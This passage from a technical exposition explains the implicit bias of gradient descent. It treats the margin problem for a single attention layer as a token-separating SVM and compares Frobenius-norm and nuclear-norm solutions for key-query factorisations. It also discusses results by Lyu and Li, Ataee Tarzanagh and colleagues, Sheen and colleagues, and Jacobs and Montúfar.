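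Ordinary gradient descent cannot reach such losses in practice. For two factors, Lyu and Li show that the loss falls roughly as 1/(t ln t), so a loss of 10⁻⁸⁷ takes a training time of about 10⁸⁵. We can avoid most of this wait by increasing the step size as the loss shrinks. Lyu and Li did this for a convolutional network on MNIST and brought the loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ in 9,000 epochs. After 10,000 epochs the normalised margin was about 1.2 × 10⁻³, compared with 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ at a fixed step size.

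### Attention as a margin problem

An attention head outputs a weighted average of its input tokens. Let the tokens be vectors a₁, …, a_T, and let z be the vector used to form the query. The head computes a score aₜᵀKQᵀz for each token, where K and Q are the trainable key and query matrices. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives weights that add up to 1.

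In attention, the factorised matrix is the key-query product X = KQᵀ, with K and Q in place of U and V. Each attention score ⟨aₜzᵀ, X⟩ is linear in X. The theorems below concern a single attention layer for binary classification. A fixed vector b turns the layer's output into a prediction, and only the attention weights are trainable.

For an example with label y, the loss is lowest if all the weight goes to the token with the largest y·bᵀaₜ, called the optimal token. Softmax never gives the other tokens a weight of exactly zero, so X grows without bound here too. The margin is now the gap in score between the optimal token and the others, and the corresponding problem is to minimise a norm of X subject to

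(a_opt − aₜ)ᵀXz ≥ 1

for every other token of every example. This is a support vector machine, a classifier with the largest possible margin, but it separates tokens instead of labelled examples.

Minimising the Frobenius norm and minimising the nuclear norm can give different matrices. Suppose two training examples have queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) and optimal tokens (2, 1) and (1, 2), and each example also contains the token (0, 0). Among matrices that satisfy the margin constraints, the one with the smallest Frobenius norm has rows (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4), rank 2 and nuclear norm 0.8. The smallest nuclear norm is ⅔, reached by the rank-one matrix whose entries are all ⅓.

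If both optimal tokens have the same value of y·bᵀa, the two examples contribute equally by symmetry. The negative gradient is then always a multiple of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which has eigenvalues 3 and 1. Gradient descent on X, started from zero, moves along this matrix, which is the Frobenius direction. If K and Q both start at αI, the eigenvalues of X are α²exp(6τ) and α²exp(2τ), where τ increases during training, so X approaches the rank-one nuclear direction.

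The scale α also matters here. With α = 1, the smaller eigenvalue falls to a tenth of the larger only when the wrong token's weight is about 5 × 10⁻²², whereas with α = 0.1 it does so when that weight is still 0.38.

### What the attention theorems prove

In *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, Ataee Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) compare the two parameterisations by minimising the loss subject to either ‖X‖_F ≤ R or ‖K‖² + ‖Q‖² ≤ 2R, then letting R go to infinity. If each example has one optimal token and some X separates these tokens from the rest, the minimisers approach the smallest-Frobenius-norm direction under the first constraint and the set of smallest-nuclear-norm directions under the second. When K and Q have fewer columns than the token dimension, the second problem also limits the rank of X.

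This result concerns the regularisation path, the sequence of best solutions as the constraint loosens. Gradient descent need not follow that path. The constraint on K and Q explicitly favours a low nuclear norm, through the same identity as weight decay.

Their gradient descent theorems cover only training X directly. One proves that descent converges to the Frobenius solution if the first gradient step separates the optimal tokens, the next iterate is large enough, and all later iterates keep a minimum normalised margin. Another shows that descent can settle on other tokens. These tokens need to beat only the competitors closest to them in attention score, and descent that starts near their corresponding direction converges to it instead of the global solution.

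Ataee Tarzanagh and colleagues rely on experiments for separate K and Q. They ran 500 random problems at each dimension, each with five examples of five tokens. As the dimension grew, the share of runs that selected all the optimal tokens approached 100 per cent for both parameterisations. In a further experiment, they measured the correlation of the trained matrices with both solutions and found that X matched the Frobenius solution and KQᵀ the nuclear one.

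Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, analyse gradient flow on K and Q themselves. They cannot use Lyu and Li's theorem, because softmax makes the model non-homogeneous. Their first theorem covers diagonal K and Q under these assumptions:

- The product KQᵀ starts at zero, but in each coordinate one of the two factors is nonzero.
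- All non-optimal tokens of an example have the same value of y·bᵀaₜ.
- The initial loss is below a stated threshold.
- X divided by its margin converges.

The limit then has the smallest nuclear norm among diagonal matrices that separate the tokens, even if the initialisation is not small. The proof uses the same hyperbolic-sine solution as for x = u² − v², and it does distinguish the two norms. For example, with the query (1, 1) and the tokens (1, 2) and (0, 0), the problem reduces to our single data point.

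The second theorem allows general K and Q but adds strong conditions. The optimal tokens of different examples must be orthogonal, and so must the queries. Each query must be parallel to its optimal token, and the other tokens must come in pairs whose components perpendicular to the optimal token cancel. K and Q must also start with singular vectors aligned to the data. Gradient flow preserves this alignment, which reduces the problem to the diagonal case.

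Under these conditions, however, the two norms have a common minimiser. In bases made from the tokens and queries, each example sets a lower bound on one diagonal entry of X, and no two examples share an entry. Setting these entries to their bounds and all others to zero minimises both norms. The theorem therefore identifies the limit but is not evidence that gradient flow favours the nuclear norm over the Frobenius norm. The norms have different minimisers in our example with two queries, but the theorem does not cover that example because its optimal tokens are not orthogonal.

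Sheen and colleagues point out that their result agrees with the low rank of trained transformer weights. Weight decay on K and Q would also lower the rank, so this agreement does not show that implicit bias is the cause.

### Mirror flow on the weights of a network

Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study deep networks whose parameters themselves follow a mirror flow and whose output scales as the power L of their weights θ. With the hyperbolic entropy as the potential, they prove that the direction of θ converges to a KKT point of minimising ‖θ‖₁ subject to margins of at least 1. They write each weight as a difference of two squares, which turns the mirror flow into gradient flow on a homogeneous model, and then apply Lyu and Li's theorem. As in that theorem, the KKT point need not be a global minimum. The result also concerns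 the sparsity of individual weights, not the rank of a product.

The scale of the potential again affects the training time but not the limit. Jacobs and Montúfar write this scale as √λ, which corresponds to 2α² for x = u² − v². With n weights, the potential behaves like the ℓ1 norm only once ‖θ‖₁ is well above n√λ. Since the margin grows like ln t, they estimate that reaching this point can take a time of order exp((n√λ)ᴸ). They recommend a λ of about 1/n², which removes the exponential dependence on n.

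In their experiments, students with 100 hidden units per layer learned from a teacher network with three. The hyperbolic entropy concentrated the weights on a few units, while gradient descent spread them over many. They also trained a VGG-16 image classifier on CIFAR-10, starting in the lazy regime. The hyperbolic entropy gave the best validation accuracy of the potentials they tried, and the network lost less accuracy when they removed its smallest weights. λ had to be small before the distribution of the weights changed noticeably, which is consistent with the estimate of training time.
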